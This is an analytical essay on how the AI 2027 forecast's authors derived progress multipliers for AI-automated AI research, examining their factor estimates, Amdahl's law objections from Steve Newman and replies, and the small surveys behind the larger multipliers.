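# How the AI 2027 authors derived their AI research speedup multipliers

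## What the multiplier measures and what the four values are

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting nonprofit, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of AI development up to superintelligence. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain has an AI by March 2027 that can do all its coding. OpenBrain uses that AI to speed up its research and reaches superintelligence in December. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, wrote the content with Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the forecaster Eli Lifland. According to the nonprofit's *About Us* page, the blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote it in a livelier style.

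A separate supplement, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), covers the period from March to December. It estimates how long the step from automated coding to superintelligence would take if computing power stayed fixed and only software improved. The median estimate is about one year, with wide margins of error. It uses "progress multipliers" of 5, 25, 250 and 2,000 for four levels of AI ability. A multiplier of 5 means that AI software would improve five times as fast with AIs of that level as with human researchers alone.

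### One week with AI, N weeks without

The multiplier measures how much AI speeds up algorithmic progress, by which Kokotajlo and Lifland mean getting better at turning computing power ("compute") into capable AI. They imagine two versions of the leading AI project, one that uses AI to speed up its algorithmic research as normal and one that may not. Neither version may increase its compute by more than a small amount, perhaps 1%. If the project without AI needs N weeks to make the progress that the project with AI makes in one week, the multiplier is N. In early 2026 of the scenario, OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5, so it makes as much algorithmic progress in a week with AI as it would in a week and a half without.

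AI researchers use models as research material as well as tools, so Kokotajlo and Lifland let the project "without AI" keep its models in what they call a static role. The project can run experiments on them or use them to generate training data, but it cannot have them propose or rank experiments, write the code, or improve the training process. In one wording of the definition, the unaided project gets no AI help at all, and in another it only goes without AIs from after 2024. The choice of wording should make little difference, because Nikola Jurkovic guessed that the chatbots and coding assistants of 2022 to 2024 made algorithmic progress only 3 to 30% faster. His guess appears in Lifland and Jurkovic's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), the companion supplement on when automated coding will arrive.

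Kokotajlo and Lifland compare each company's AI against the staff and compute that OpenBrain would have had if growth had continued on trend with no research automation. Otherwise, a company could raise its multiplier by firing the researchers its AIs had made redundant, even if the AIs hadn't improved. The two authors call this baseline the least bad solution they could find. A multiplier of 5 is therefore relative to that baseline, not to the people the company employs at the time.

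### What a multiplier of 5 leaves out

A 5x multiplier does not make AI as a whole improve five times as fast, because AI also improves when companies buy more chips. The AI Futures Project attributes about half of current progress to better algorithms and the other half to more compute. Automated researchers do little in the short run to speed up chip deliveries, so the compute half carries on at its usual pace. When OpenBrain's multiplier reaches 10x in June 2027 of the scenario, its total progress is therefore only about five times the normal rate. By the same arithmetic a multiplier of 5 gives (5 + 1) / 2, or three times the normal rate. (Inside the takeoff forecast the distinction drops out. Kokotajlo and Lifland hold compute constant there, so software is the only source of progress.)

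The multiplier also excludes diminishing returns over time, which is easier to get wrong. Research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, for AIs as much as for people. The multiplier only compares the speed of AI-assisted and unaided research from the same starting point, and doesn't measure how fast either is moving. AI 2027 gives the example of a model as good as GPT-4 whose training cost halves every year under ordinary human research. If AI then takes over the research with a multiplier of 100, the cost halves every 3.65 days. The halving cannot continue indefinitely. If human researchers would have reached hard limits after another five to ten years, the AIs reach them after 18 to 37 days.

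Lifland gave a more extreme version to Filan in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a 2026 episode of the podcast AXRP. An AI with a multiplier of a million would make very little progress if algorithms were already close to as good as they can get, but the same AI would speed up progress enormously today. Multipliers from different dates therefore can't be compared to tell how fast progress is at each date. Lifland and Jurkovic made a similar mistake in the timelines supplement by treating a doubled multiplier as a doubled rate of software progress. Lifland and colleagues corrected the error in the replacement model, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), and renamed the multiplier "AI software R&D uplift".

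The takeoff forecast accounts for diminishing returns separately, in the human-only years. These are the time OpenBrain's human staff would need to reach the next milestone after building a given AI if they could not use that AI for research. The staff size and chips stay the same, and no training run may be bigger than the last one. Since the multiplier compares AI-assisted and unaided research over that same stretch of difficulty, the forecast can use it to shorten the human-only years into calendar time.

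### The four milestones

The first milestone is the superhuman coder (SC). It handles the coding tasks in AI research, such as implementing an experiment, but need not be good at deciding which experiments to run. With 5% of its compute budget, the company must be able to run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers, and each agent must on average finish its coding tasks in a thirtieth of the time that the company's best coder takes. (Lifland and Jurkovic's version counts research engineers instead of researchers.) The speed requirement applies to completing tasks, so an agent need not think or type 30 times faster than a person, and time spent waiting for experiments does not count against it. Together, the agents must also cover enough specialities to match other top coders.

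In the AI Futures Project's later paraphrase, a company with a superhuman coder (SC) is as productive as one that made all its coders as good as its best, then made 30 copies of each and ran them 30 times as fast. That is 900 times the coding labour, not counting the gain in skill. In the scenario, OpenBrain's SC workforce is equivalent to 50,000 copies of the best human coder working at 30 times human speed, compared with a human research staff of about 1,700.

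A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) can do the whole job of the best human AI researcher, including choosing the experiments. As with a superhuman coder (SC), it must be 30 times faster than the human, and there must be 30 times as many agents as human workers. Kokotajlo and Lifland think there is a 15% chance that the first SC will already be an SAR, partly because people have often guessed wrong about which skills will be hard for machines.

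The superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) keeps the speed and the numbers and adds skill. Its lead over an SAR is twice as large as an SAR's lead over an automated version of the company's median researcher, on a logarithmic scale. If the best researcher's work is worth four times the median researcher's, which is two doublings, then an SIAR's is worth four doublings more than the best researcher's, or 16 times as much. Worth here means the value of the thinking, before any shortage of compute limits what comes of it. (The definition also contains the phrase "2 doublings more", which strictly would mean adding two doublings to the gap instead of multiplying it by two. The later calculations multiply.)

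Artificial superintelligence (ASI) extends the idea to every cognitive task. In each field, the gap between an ASI and the best human professional is again twice the gap between that person and the median professional. The comparison group is now the whole profession instead of the staff of one elite company.

| Milestone | Reached in the scenario | Progress multiplier | Human-only years to the next milestone (median and 80% interval) |
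|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC) | March 2027 | 5x | 15% chance of zero; otherwise 4 (1.5 to 10) |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | August 2027 | 25x | 19 (2.3 to 380) |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | November 2027 | 250x | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | December 2027 | 2,000x | none |

The multipliers in the story differ a little from these. OpenBrain's first superhuman coder gives it a multiplier of 4x. The multiplier is 25x in August 2027, and a stronger system raises it to 50x by September. Lifland explained the difference to Filan by saying that changing the scenario's pace would have required a lot of rewriting. The takeoff forecast helped space out the milestones, but otherwise served mainly to explain the authors' reasoning.

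Many of the ranges in the forecast are lognormal distributions, meaning that the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. This tends to happen when many factors multiply together. An 80% interval leaves a 10% chance that the value falls below the range and a 10% chance that it falls above. Kokotajlo and Lifland calculate multipliers with 90% intervals, which leave 5% on each side. The median of a lognormal is the geometric mean of the two bounds, so a range of 1.5 to 10 years has a median of √15, or just under 4 years.

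Some of the intervals are very wide, and the authors think the million years at the upper end of the third row's interval is probably too high. Their simulation uses distributions for the human-only years but a single number for each multiplier, because Kokotajlo and Lifland ran out of time to model the uncertainty in the multipliers.

They write that the 5x multiplier for a superhuman coder "is just a guess" and that the true value could be substantially higher or lower. Lifland told Filan that the multipliers came from rough calculations and surveys. Kokotajlo chose some of the forecast's parameters and Lifland chose others, because they didn't have time to each estimate all of them independently, and they say the result is closer to Kokotajlo's view. They commissioned estimates from professional forecasters at FutureSearch, but the ones they report are of the time between milestones, not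 of the multipliers. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment, and involves high levels of uncertainty". They argue that any takeoff forecast has to rely partly on judgment because there is too little evidence to extrapolate from. That seems right, but it is a reason to forecast with wide ranges and doesn't support choosing a multiplier of 25 over, say, 8.

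### Implementing experiments and selecting them

All the multiplier calculations start by dividing AI research into experiment implementation and experiment selection. Implementation is coding, running and monitoring experiments. Selection is coming up with ideas, deciding which to try first and working out what the results mean. Kokotajlo and Lifland also call skill at selection "research taste". A superhuman coder has mastered implementation, though human scientists typically still direct it. A superhuman AI researcher has mastered both implementation and selection.

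The milestones are ordered on the assumption that implementation is the easier of the two to automate. Plenty of code exists to train on, and a developer can check whether a program works far more easily than whether an experiment was worth running. This also makes it easier to generate more training data. The researchers Owen interviewed for the research institute Epoch AI (*Automation of AI R&D*, 2024) also thought engineering tasks were more automatable than idea generation, and expected near-term automation to centre on coding.

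Two categories are few for work as varied as AI research. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, a later attempt at an inventory, has six categories and more than sixty tasks, each scored from 0 to 5 for how far current AIs automate it. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that their picture is simplified and describe real research as loops within loops, where even a small piece of coding involves having an idea, trying it and looking at what happened. A good coder must therefore already have some taste, so the line between an SC and an SAR is blurrier than it appears in the table.

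The distinction between coding and selecting experiments matters because fixed compute limits them differently. Faster coding shortens the gaps between experiments, but the experiments still take time to run on the company's chips, so further coding speedups eventually help little. Better selection gets more out of each experiment. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that if an AI picks experiments that are three times as valuable on average, progress is three times as fast with the same chips and run times.

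Kokotajlo and Lifland use this to answer an objection based on Amdahl's law, the rule in computing that the part of a job you cannot speed up limits the speedup of the whole. According to the objection, if some task takes up 10% of researchers' time and AI cannot speed it up, research can never go more than ten times as fast. They ask the reader to imagine an AI that is brilliant at choosing experiments but no help in implementing them, at a company where implementation takes half of everyone's time. Amdahl's law would cap the speedup at 2x, but if the AI's experiments are good enough, the company will learn more than twice as much per month.

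I think the reply succeeds, but only for AIs with exceptional taste. An AI whose only advantage is fast, cheap coding is much less able to get around the cap, because it can only make experiments that someone else has chosen more efficient. This is why the first multiplier in the table is only 5, even with about 900 times as much coding labour.

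## 5x for a superhuman coder: a product of five guessed factors

Kokotajlo and Lifland first guess that a superhuman coder (SC) would speed up coding about 100-fold. The SC's speed alone accounts for a factor of 30, so they are treating the extra copies and skill as together worth only another factor of about three.

Research as a whole speeds up far less than that, because running experiments, discussing the results and deciding what to try next still take time. Kokotajlo and Lifland write that they don't know the overall speedup, and they get their best guess by multiplying five factors that are themselves guesses.

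The 100x coding speedup only supports the claim that coding time becomes negligible. It is not one of the five factors, and the rest of the calculation would be the same if coding became 50 or 500 times faster instead.

### Getting more from the same chips

Kokotajlo and Lifland describe a research process in which most of the company's compute goes to one big training run and several teams share the rest. Each team does about one small training run a week, with even smaller runs in between to test and debug its code. Promising ideas move up to larger experiments, and the best ideas end up in the big run. While one team writes code, the chips run another team's experiments.

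The chips are therefore already busy before the SC arrives, which leaves little idle time for faster coding to fill. To speed up research, the company has to make more progress per hour of chip time. Four of the five factors are guesses about how much an SC would help with this, and the fifth is a penalty.

The largest factor, 1.5 to 3, is for flexible prioritization. Companies divide their chips among several projects, even though some matter more, because a single team can't make good use of all the chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine a top team that normally has 20% of the compute. Giving it 100% would make it only about 1.5 times as fast, because it would still spend much of its time coding while the chips sat idle or did something unimportant. That gain isn't worth taking the chips away from the other teams. With an SC, the team can launch its next experiment almost as soon as the last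 one finishes, so five times the compute makes it about five times as fast.

These numbers are consistent if a team alternates between writing code and running experiments. Five times the compute gives a 1.5x speedup if coding takes about 58% of the team's time and experiments take the other 42%. If coding then becomes 100 times faster, the same increase in compute makes the team 4.7 times as fast as it would be without the extra compute.

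Speeding up one team 5x doesn't speed up the whole company 5x, because the other teams lose their chips. The company gains only if the top project is more valuable than the projects it displaces. If an hour of chip time on the top project produces twice as much progress as an average hour, concentrating on that project doubles progress. The range of 1.5 to 3 is in effect a guess about how much projects differ in value and how long the best one stays the best, and Kokotajlo and Lifland offer no evidence on either.

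AI 2027 guesses that smaller experiments contribute a further factor of 1.2 to 2. With so much engineering labour available, every project can look for ways to use less compute. Some research loses most of its value at a small scale, but the company can shift effort towards research that doesn't, such as building elaborate scaffolds, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks.

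Wasting less compute contributes another factor of 1.2 to 2. SCs could check even small experiments for bugs before they start, then watch them in real time. At frontier companies today, medium-sized experiments commonly run overnight with nobody watching. An SC could stop a run as soon as it had clearly worked or failed, and could rewrite code to make fuller use of the chips. This factor overlaps somewhat with the previous one, since both involve getting the same result from less compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland put a question mark after their suggestion that the gain from smaller experiments "stacks" with the gain from prioritization, but they multiply all the factors together.

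More elaborate experiments contribute a factor of 1.1 to 1.5. Engineers who can write far more code can test several variables at once or rule out more alternative explanations for a result.

The penalty is for lack of diversity. SCs are copies of one another, so they may share blind spots. An SC that gets stuck can't turn to another SC that thinks differently, though it can still ask the human staff. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that this lack of diversity multiplies progress by between 0.8 and 1.

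### Redoing the multiplication

| Factor | Guessed range | Geometric midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible prioritization | 1.5 to 3 | 2.12 |
| Smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 | 1.55 |
| Less waste | 1.2 to 2 | 1.55 |
| Fancier experiments | 1.1 to 1.5 | 1.28 |
| Lack of diversity | 0.8 to 1 | 0.89 |
| Product | 1.9 to 18 | 5.85 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland combined the ranges in Guesstimate, a spreadsheet tool for uncertain quantities, and got a speedup of 5.8x with a 90% interval of 3.4 to 10. They mention "four speedup estimates", but the published figure requires all five factors. Without the diversity penalty, the midpoints of the other four multiply to 6.5.

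The interval can also be reproduced by assuming that each range is the 90% interval of a lognormal distribution and that the five factors are independent. On a natural logarithmic scale, the ranges extend 0.35, 0.26, 0.26, 0.16 and 0.11 on either side of their midpoints. The half-width for the product is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is 0.54. This corresponds to a factor of 1.71, and dividing and multiplying 5.85 by that factor gives 3.4 and 10.

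The five guesses are unlikely to be independent. If one is too high, that is a reason to suspect the others are too. Kokotajlo and Lifland made all five, and the four gains all depend on whether plentiful coding labour can make up for scarce compute. If that is harder than they expect, all four gains will be smaller.

If the errors are perfectly correlated, the half-widths add up and the 90% interval becomes 1.9 to 18. The midpoint stays at 5.85, but the chance of a multiplier below 3 rises from about 2% to about 16%. The truth presumably lies somewhere between these two cases. Kokotajlo and Lifland warn that their interval covers only uncertainty within the model and that their overall uncertainty is larger.

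Multiplying guesses like these may also make the midpoint too high. For a later multiplier, Kokotajlo and Lifland use estimates from five current or former employees of frontier AI companies of how much many fast AI copies of a company's staff would speed up its work. Their direct estimates of the overall speedup averaged about 5x, but their estimates for individual sources of speedup, such as debugging experiments in advance and prioritizing better, multiplied to an average of about 14x. The mismatch doesn't show which answer is right, but Kokotajlo and Lifland relied on the direct one. Scaling 5.85 down in the same proportion would give the SC a multiplier of about 2.

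They settled on 5 after weighing several considerations without putting numbers on them. SCs might help in ways the five factors leave out, for instance by building richer training environments with better-designed rewards, which would make models smarter without improving anyone's scientific understanding. SCs would also help a little with choosing experiments. But there may be bottlenecks nobody has thought of, and the time people need to think and plan might become a limit sooner than expected.

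Kokotajlo and Lifland also went lower because an extended version of the same method gives 417x for a superhuman AI researcher, which they thought implausible and replaced with 25x. This warrants a larger reduction than rounding 5.8 down to 5. A method that overshoots by a factor of 17 at one milestone may well overshoot at the previous one, even if it multiplies fewer factors there.

### How much can come from faster coding alone

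Amdahl's law gives an outside check. If coding makes up a share *p* of the work and becomes *s* times faster, while all the other work takes as long as before, the overall speedup is

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Half is a reasonable value for *p*. When Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, asks people what value they find plausible, the median answer is roughly half (Kwa 2026). If coding is half the work and becomes 100 times faster, the formula gives 1 / (0.5 + 0.005), or 1.98x. Infinitely fast coding would give only 2x. For a 100-fold coding speedup alone to produce 5x, coding would have to make up 81% of the work.

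If the share is one half, the company has to gain another factor of about 2.5 by changing how it does research. Kokotajlo and Lifland's factors are changes of this kind, such as moving all the chips to one project or watching every run, so Amdahl's law doesn't refute their estimate. But it does mean that most of the 5x depends on how well the company reorganises its research around fast coding.

Amdahl's law also assumes a fixed mix of coding and other work. In practice researchers can sometimes replace one with the other, for example by writing an extra analysis tool instead of puzzling over raw results. Kwa uses a standard formula from economics that allows for this:

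*U* = [*p* × *s*^(σ − 1) + (1 − *p*)]^(1/(σ − 1))

*U* is how many times as much work a researcher gets done, and σ measures how easily coding and other work can replace each other. When σ is 0, the formula is Amdahl's law. As σ approaches 1, the formula approaches *s* to the power *p*, so a 100x speedup on half the work gives a *U* of 10.

Kwa argues that σ is at least about 0.5. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that each of its engineers now produces eight times as much code per day. If coding and other work had to stay in a fixed ratio, and coding were half the work, code output could at most double. Anthropic adds that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. Kwa agrees that AI-written code may be wordier or less useful, but the overstatement would have to be very large for the real increase to be only twofold.

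With the same number of chips, researchers who get ten times as much done make progress less than ten times as fast. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit, estimates that the speed of algorithmic progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labour is how fast the staff work at everything they do. By this formula, with compute fixed, the staff would have to work about 19 times as fast to reach a multiplier of 5. Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and considers 0.3 or 0.7 for labour somewhat plausible too.

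Combining Kwa's formula with Greenblatt's gives a rough estimate of what an SC would achieve, with coding at half the work and 100 times faster:

| How easily coding replaces other work | Work done per researcher | Progress multiplier, labour exponent 0.55 | Progress multiplier, labour exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (σ = 0, Amdahl's law) | 1.98x | 1.5x | 1.6x |
| With difficulty (σ = 0.5) | 3.3x | 1.9x | 2.3x |
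| Fairly easily (σ = 1) | 10x | 3.5x | 5.0x |

These formulas give a multiplier of 5 only if researchers can replace other work with coding fairly easily and compute matters less than Greenblatt thinks most likely. His central exponent gives 1.5x to 3.5x. The estimate leaves out any help an SC gives with choosing experiments, which would raise it somewhat.

### Newman's objection

Steve Newman, who writes the blog Second Thoughts, used Amdahl's law to criticise the whole series of multipliers in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (April 2025). He argued that improving AI takes more than designing, running and analysing experiments. Companies also collect and clean data, design evaluations, manage training runs and test for safety, and the list will probably grow as models become more complex. Some of these activities will be harder to automate than others. Amdahl's law often starts to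 matter when engineers try to make a system only twice as fast, and a 2,000x speedup leaves almost no room for slow steps.

Newman gave an example in the comments. Suppose AI research consists of 200 activities that each make up at least 0.1% of the work. AIs become vastly better than humans at 150 of them and moderately better at 40, but are little or no help with the remaining 10. Those ten activities make up at least 1% of the work, so research can go at most 100 times as fast.

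Kokotajlo and Lifland had already answered a simpler version of this objection by arguing that better-chosen experiments multiply the value of the whole process. Newman replied that this works if progress is the product of only experiment quality and speed, but that with many different activities, excellence at one won't always make up for slowness at another. He also thought that choosing experiments well is an advanced skill that AIs would probably acquire well after they could implement experiments. If so, exceptional taste in experiments can't explain the SC's 5x, because an AI can qualify as an SC without it.

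Lifland conceded that Newman's objection was more sophisticated than the one the forecast had addressed, but he disagreed about the timing. Coding projects that take a person months are often vague, and it is hard to tell partway through whether they are going well. An AI that can handle them must already have learned much of the judgement that other research tasks require, so Lifland expects AIs to master coding and those other tasks fairly close together. He also sees research taste as a single general skill. Kokotajlo thought that the forecast already accounted for the bottlenecks, though he stressed that he was very uncertain.

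Greenblatt's comments did more to change Newman's mind. He asked Newman to consider pure mathematics, which for simplicity he assumed needs no compute. If someone made a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians and ran them at 1,000 times human speed, Greenblatt would expect progress to be more than 1,000 times as fast, even though mathematics also involves many different tasks. Newman's argument applied equally to mathematics, so if it failed there, it should fail for AI research too. AI research differs in needing compute for experiments, and Greenblatt thought that any argument for a cap had to rest on that difference.

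He also pointed out that the later milestones are defined so that the AI has no weak spots. Even if a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is no better than a human at Newman's ten difficult activities, it does them 30 times as fast, which raises the cap on the speedup from 100x to 3,000x.

Newman answered that speed is no help with tasks that AIs do badly, and that an army of very fast agents might not be worth much if they chose poor experiments. But such an army would not count as an SAR. Greenblatt suggested that Newman really disagreed about either how long it would take to get from an SC to an SAR or how much an SC would speed up research. Newman said this was a fair description of his objection.

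Newman had thought "AI researcher" covered only the work of people with that job title, and was startled to learn that Greenblatt expected an SAR to be better than humans at basically everything except vision. Greenblatt then softened this to matching the best human experts at basically everything else. Newman accepted that his argument from Amdahl's law had mostly depended on this misunderstanding. He later withdrew his claim that hard-to-automate tasks would hold research back once AIs had reached each milestone, but added that such broadly defined milestones might take longer to reach.

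### What remains of the objection

Newman's concession supports the multipliers of 25, 250 and 2,000 much more than it supports the 5, because the SC's definition covers only engineering and every other research task can still slow the company down. Greenblatt agreed that Newman's point about varied tasks applies to the SC, but doubted that it would make a huge difference to the overall forecast. In a later essay, *When Decades Become Days*, Newman argued that automating 80% of an engineer's work would not be nearly enough for a 5x speedup. Even if it made the staff five times as productive, progress would speed up by less than that because it also depends on chips and data. The AI would have to automate much more than 80% of research or have another advantage, such as better taste.

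The later milestones also rule out only the bottlenecks that their definitions cover. Lifland told Newman that the definitions should cover everything researchers and engineers at AI companies do to improve their AIs' research abilities. He was inclined to leave out work that other people do, chiefly data collection, and to treat it separately. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect synthetic data to reduce the need for data from people. If it doesn't, collecting that data could slow even a company full of SARs.

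Compute limits all four multipliers, however broad the definitions are. Greenblatt thought much better taste and perfect implementation could make experiments more than 100 times as useful for the same compute, but he still thought the multipliers in AI 2027 were too high. He also thought the human-only times were somewhat too long, which partly offsets the high multipliers. On balance, he expected a somewhat slower takeoff, with a substantial chance of a much slower one.

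By the end of the scenario, research is going 2,500 times as fast as it would without AI. In Newman's example of how AIs might achieve this with the same chips, they choose experiments that are ten times better, learn five times as much from each one, avoid bugs that would otherwise waste half of all experiments, and use one twenty-fifth of the compute per experiment. Newman calls any one of these steps a remarkable achievement.

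In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland approach the compute question from the opposite direction. They imagine a company with a normal AI company's compute but only a fifth of its staff, no researchers above the median, and only a week to do what the normal company does in a year. They guess that the normal company could match this slow company's total progress in at most a tenth of a year. If having fewer, slower and weaker researchers would hold a company back that much, then having more, faster and better ones should help by a similar amount. For a company with 50 times as many researchers, all world-class and 50 times as fast, Greenblatt's best guess is a speedup of about 20x.

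The comparison assumes that adding labour helps about as much as removing it hurts, which isn't true of every kind of production. A farmer with a hundredth of the usual water will grow far less wheat, but a hundred times as much water won't help much. Greenblatt doubts that today's mix of labour and compute in AI research happens to be the point beyond which more labour stops helping, because the field's compute has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012. This argument doesn't establish how large the gain from more labour would be, and Greenblatt suggests that experiments with different amounts of labour could be more informative.

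Newman and Greenblatt later contributed to *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a workshop about automating AI research. In it, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) found no consensus on whether tasks that resist automation would keep limiting progress, as Amdahl's law suggests, or whether faster research would soon overcome them. They warn that new data may not settle the question, because each side can explain away unwelcome results. If an AI struggles to operate a mouse and keyboard, for example, people who expect slow progress can blame a lack of general intelligence, while people who expect fast progress can blame the software that connects the AI to the computer.

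## The four informal surveys behind the larger multipliers

To estimate the multipliers of 25, 250 and 2,000, Kokotajlo and Lifland drew on their own guesses and four small surveys of people who work on AI.

| Survey | Respondents | Hypothetical | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter poll | 185 people | Your own research with 10x the compute | 1.2x to 2x as fast (median) |
| Slack poll | 6 AI safety researchers | Your own research with 10x the compute, or with a tenth of it | 1.18x and 0.6x as fast (medians) |
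| Survey of friends, November 2024 to March 2025 | 8 current or former researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind | A company where everyone is as good as its best, compared with one where everyone is as good as its median | 6.25x as fast, or 3.25x from research taste alone (medians) |
| Interviews, March 2024 | 5 current or former researchers at leading AI companies | 30 AI copies of every employee, each 30 times as fast | About 5x as fast (geometric mean) |

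The Slack poll, the survey of friends and the interviews all informed the 25x multiplier for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). The 250x and 2,000x multipliers depend on the survey of friends. The Twitter poll supplied no number, but it affected how Kokotajlo and Lifland adjusted the Slack answers.

### Research with more compute or less

Replacing a company's researchers with AIs that work 30 times as fast doesn't speed up its chips, so each hour of research gets a thirtieth as much compute. To estimate how much this would slow progress, Kokotajlo and Lifland used polls that asked researchers how much faster their overall research progress would be with ten times as much compute as they have now, and how much slower it would be with a tenth as much. They give no date for either poll.

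From the Twitter survey, Kokotajlo and Lifland report only the answers about having more compute. Of the 185 respondents, 25.6% expected to be less than 20% faster, 37.5% chose a middle band, and 36.8% expected to be more than twice as fast. The forecast gives the middle band as 20 to 200% faster, which overlaps with the top band because 200% faster means three times as fast. The middle band presumably ended at 100%, because they put the median between 1.2x and 2x, "toward the high end". If answers were spread evenly within that band, the median was about 1.7x.

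The six Slack respondents expected less from extra compute. Their answers were 1.01x to 1.1x, 1.02x to 1.1x, 1.1x, 1.25x, 1.3x and more than 1.5x, with a median of 1.18x. For a tenth of the compute, the answers were 0.2x, a little under 0.5x, 0.5x to 0.9x, and 0.75x to 0.9x. Another respondent gave 1x for theoretical and 0.5x for empirical research. The forecast counted that answer as two data points, which gives a median of 0.6x. Work at frontier companies is mostly empirical, and leaving out the 1x for theory lowers the median to 0.5x.

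Losing compute should hurt researchers more than gaining it would help, because they run their most valuable experiments first. The 185 Twitter answers are therefore not a substitute for answers about having less compute. The only survey evidence on that question is the handful of Slack replies.

Kokotajlo and Lifland "speculate" that a frontier company with a tenth of its compute would progress at 0.4x its current speed. They went below 0.6x and 0.5x because they thought the Slack respondents did less compute-intensive work than the Twitter respondents, who in turn might do less compute-intensive work than frontier researchers. Adjusting downward is reasonable, because CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found in a survey of AI researchers that heavier users of compute worried more that a lack of it would limit their contributions. The size of the adjustment is a guess,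 though the result is close to the 0.35x implied by Greenblatt's exponent of 0.45 for compute, itself a judgement.

Kokotajlo and Lifland concede that the two polls are informal, have few respondents and leave wide error bars, but call them "better than nothing". The polls do provide some evidence. Even the most pessimistic Slack respondent expected to keep a fifth of the progress with a tenth of the compute, so nobody in that poll thought progress was proportional to compute. But the multiplier depends heavily on how far the relationship is from proportional, and the answers range from 0.2x to 1x.

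### The best researchers and the median ones

Kokotajlo and Lifland themselves surveyed current and former OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff among their friends. In their paraphrase, they asked how much faster research would go if everyone in the company were as good as its best people rather than its median people. They estimated 4x before seeing any answers, and the median of the eight answers was 6.25x. When the people differed only in research taste, the median was 3.25x.

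AI 2027 reports the medians without the individual answers, so it is hard to tell how closely the eight people agreed. The median of eight answers is the average of the middle two, and changing a single answer can shift it noticeably.

The exact wording of the question also matters. Elsewhere in the forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland describe the survey as comparing a company of copies of the best researcher with a company of copies of the median one, on a fixed compute budget. Copies of one brilliant person would share blind spots that a varied staff of brilliant people would not. "The best" could also mean the best person overall or the best in each speciality. The first paraphrase doesn't mention compute, so someone who answered that version might have forgotten that the brilliant staff would still be limited to the same amount of it.

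The respondents had worked with both excellent and ordinary colleagues, but they had never seen a company staffed entirely by either. A colleague's results are also an imperfect guide to skill, because a star researcher may get more compute, better collaborators and first choice of projects. Respondents who judged skill by results may have credited the researcher with some of what those advantages produced.

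### Thirty fast copies of everyone

The interviews come from *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), written by Jared Leibowich, Nikola Jurkovic and Tom Davidson and published by the research organisation Forethought. In March 2024 they asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that 30 AI copies of each employee were at work, each 30 times as fast as the original but no more capable. In this scenario, compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent rate, and the company would have extra compute to run the copies.

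The interviewers asked about the overall pace of progress in AI capabilities. Specifically, they asked how long 3, 10 or 30 years of normal progress would take with the copies. Not everyone answered for those periods.

| Researcher | Normal time for the progress, and time with the copies | Implied speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years in 2; 10 years in 4 or 5; 30 years in 10 | 1.5x to 3x |
| 2 | 5 years in 18 months | 3.3x |
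| 3 | 60 years in 3 | 20x |
| 4 | 3 years in 0.3; 10 years in 3 or 4 | 2.5x to 10x |
| 5 | 3 years in 1; 10 years in 1 or 2 | 3x to 10x |

Forethought summarises the answers as 2x to 20x, while Kokotajlo and Lifland give a range of 1.5x to 20x, with a geometric mean of about 5x. Using each person's answer for the shortest period gives almost exactly that mean, and using the longest period gives 5.2x, so the choice of period hardly matters.

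The mean depends much more on which researchers are included. Without researcher 3 it falls to 3.5x, and without researcher 1 it rises to 6.7x. The median of the five short-period answers is only 3.3x. Kokotajlo and Lifland used medians for the other three surveys, and they don't explain why they used a geometric mean here.

The interviewees also disagreed about whether the speedup would grow or shrink over time, a difference that a single multiplier averages out. Researcher 4 expected a tenfold speedup over the first three years' worth of progress but only about threefold over ten years' worth. Researchers 1 and 5 gave larger speedups for the longer periods. One interviewee argued that algorithmic gains would diminish once the company had used up the easy ones, unless compute grew to match. Another expected a paradigm shift within 3 to 10 years, comparable to the transformer (the neural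 network design behind today's language models), and thought that abundant labour would greatly speed up the exploratory work.

Most of the five saw the time that experiments take to run as the main constraint, but they differed on how far better choices of experiment could get around it. One said that many people are already very good at choosing experiments, and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could become. Another thought that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, so the copies might find more of the valuable ones. Researchers from leading companies thus gave nearly opposite answers to a question close to the one behind the 3.25x multiplier for research taste.

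### Why the factors multiply to 14x

The interviewers also asked about possible sources of speedup one at a time: experiments without bugs, better-designed experiments, smaller experiments, and better allocation of people and chips. The 14x average comes from these answers, while the direct estimates averaged 5x. Kokotajlo and Lifland find the mismatch unsurprising, given the huge uncertainties and how little time people spent on the questions.

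In the individual answers that Forethought published, one person accounts for most of the gap. Researcher 3 guessed 2x to 5x for eliminating bugs, 2x to 4x for better design, 10x for smaller experiments and 10x to 100x for better allocation. These multiply to between 400x and 20,000x, but their direct answer was 20x. Researcher 1's factors multiply to 1.9x, within the range of their direct answers. Researcher 5's factors multiply to about 1.5x, well below their direct answer of at least 3x.

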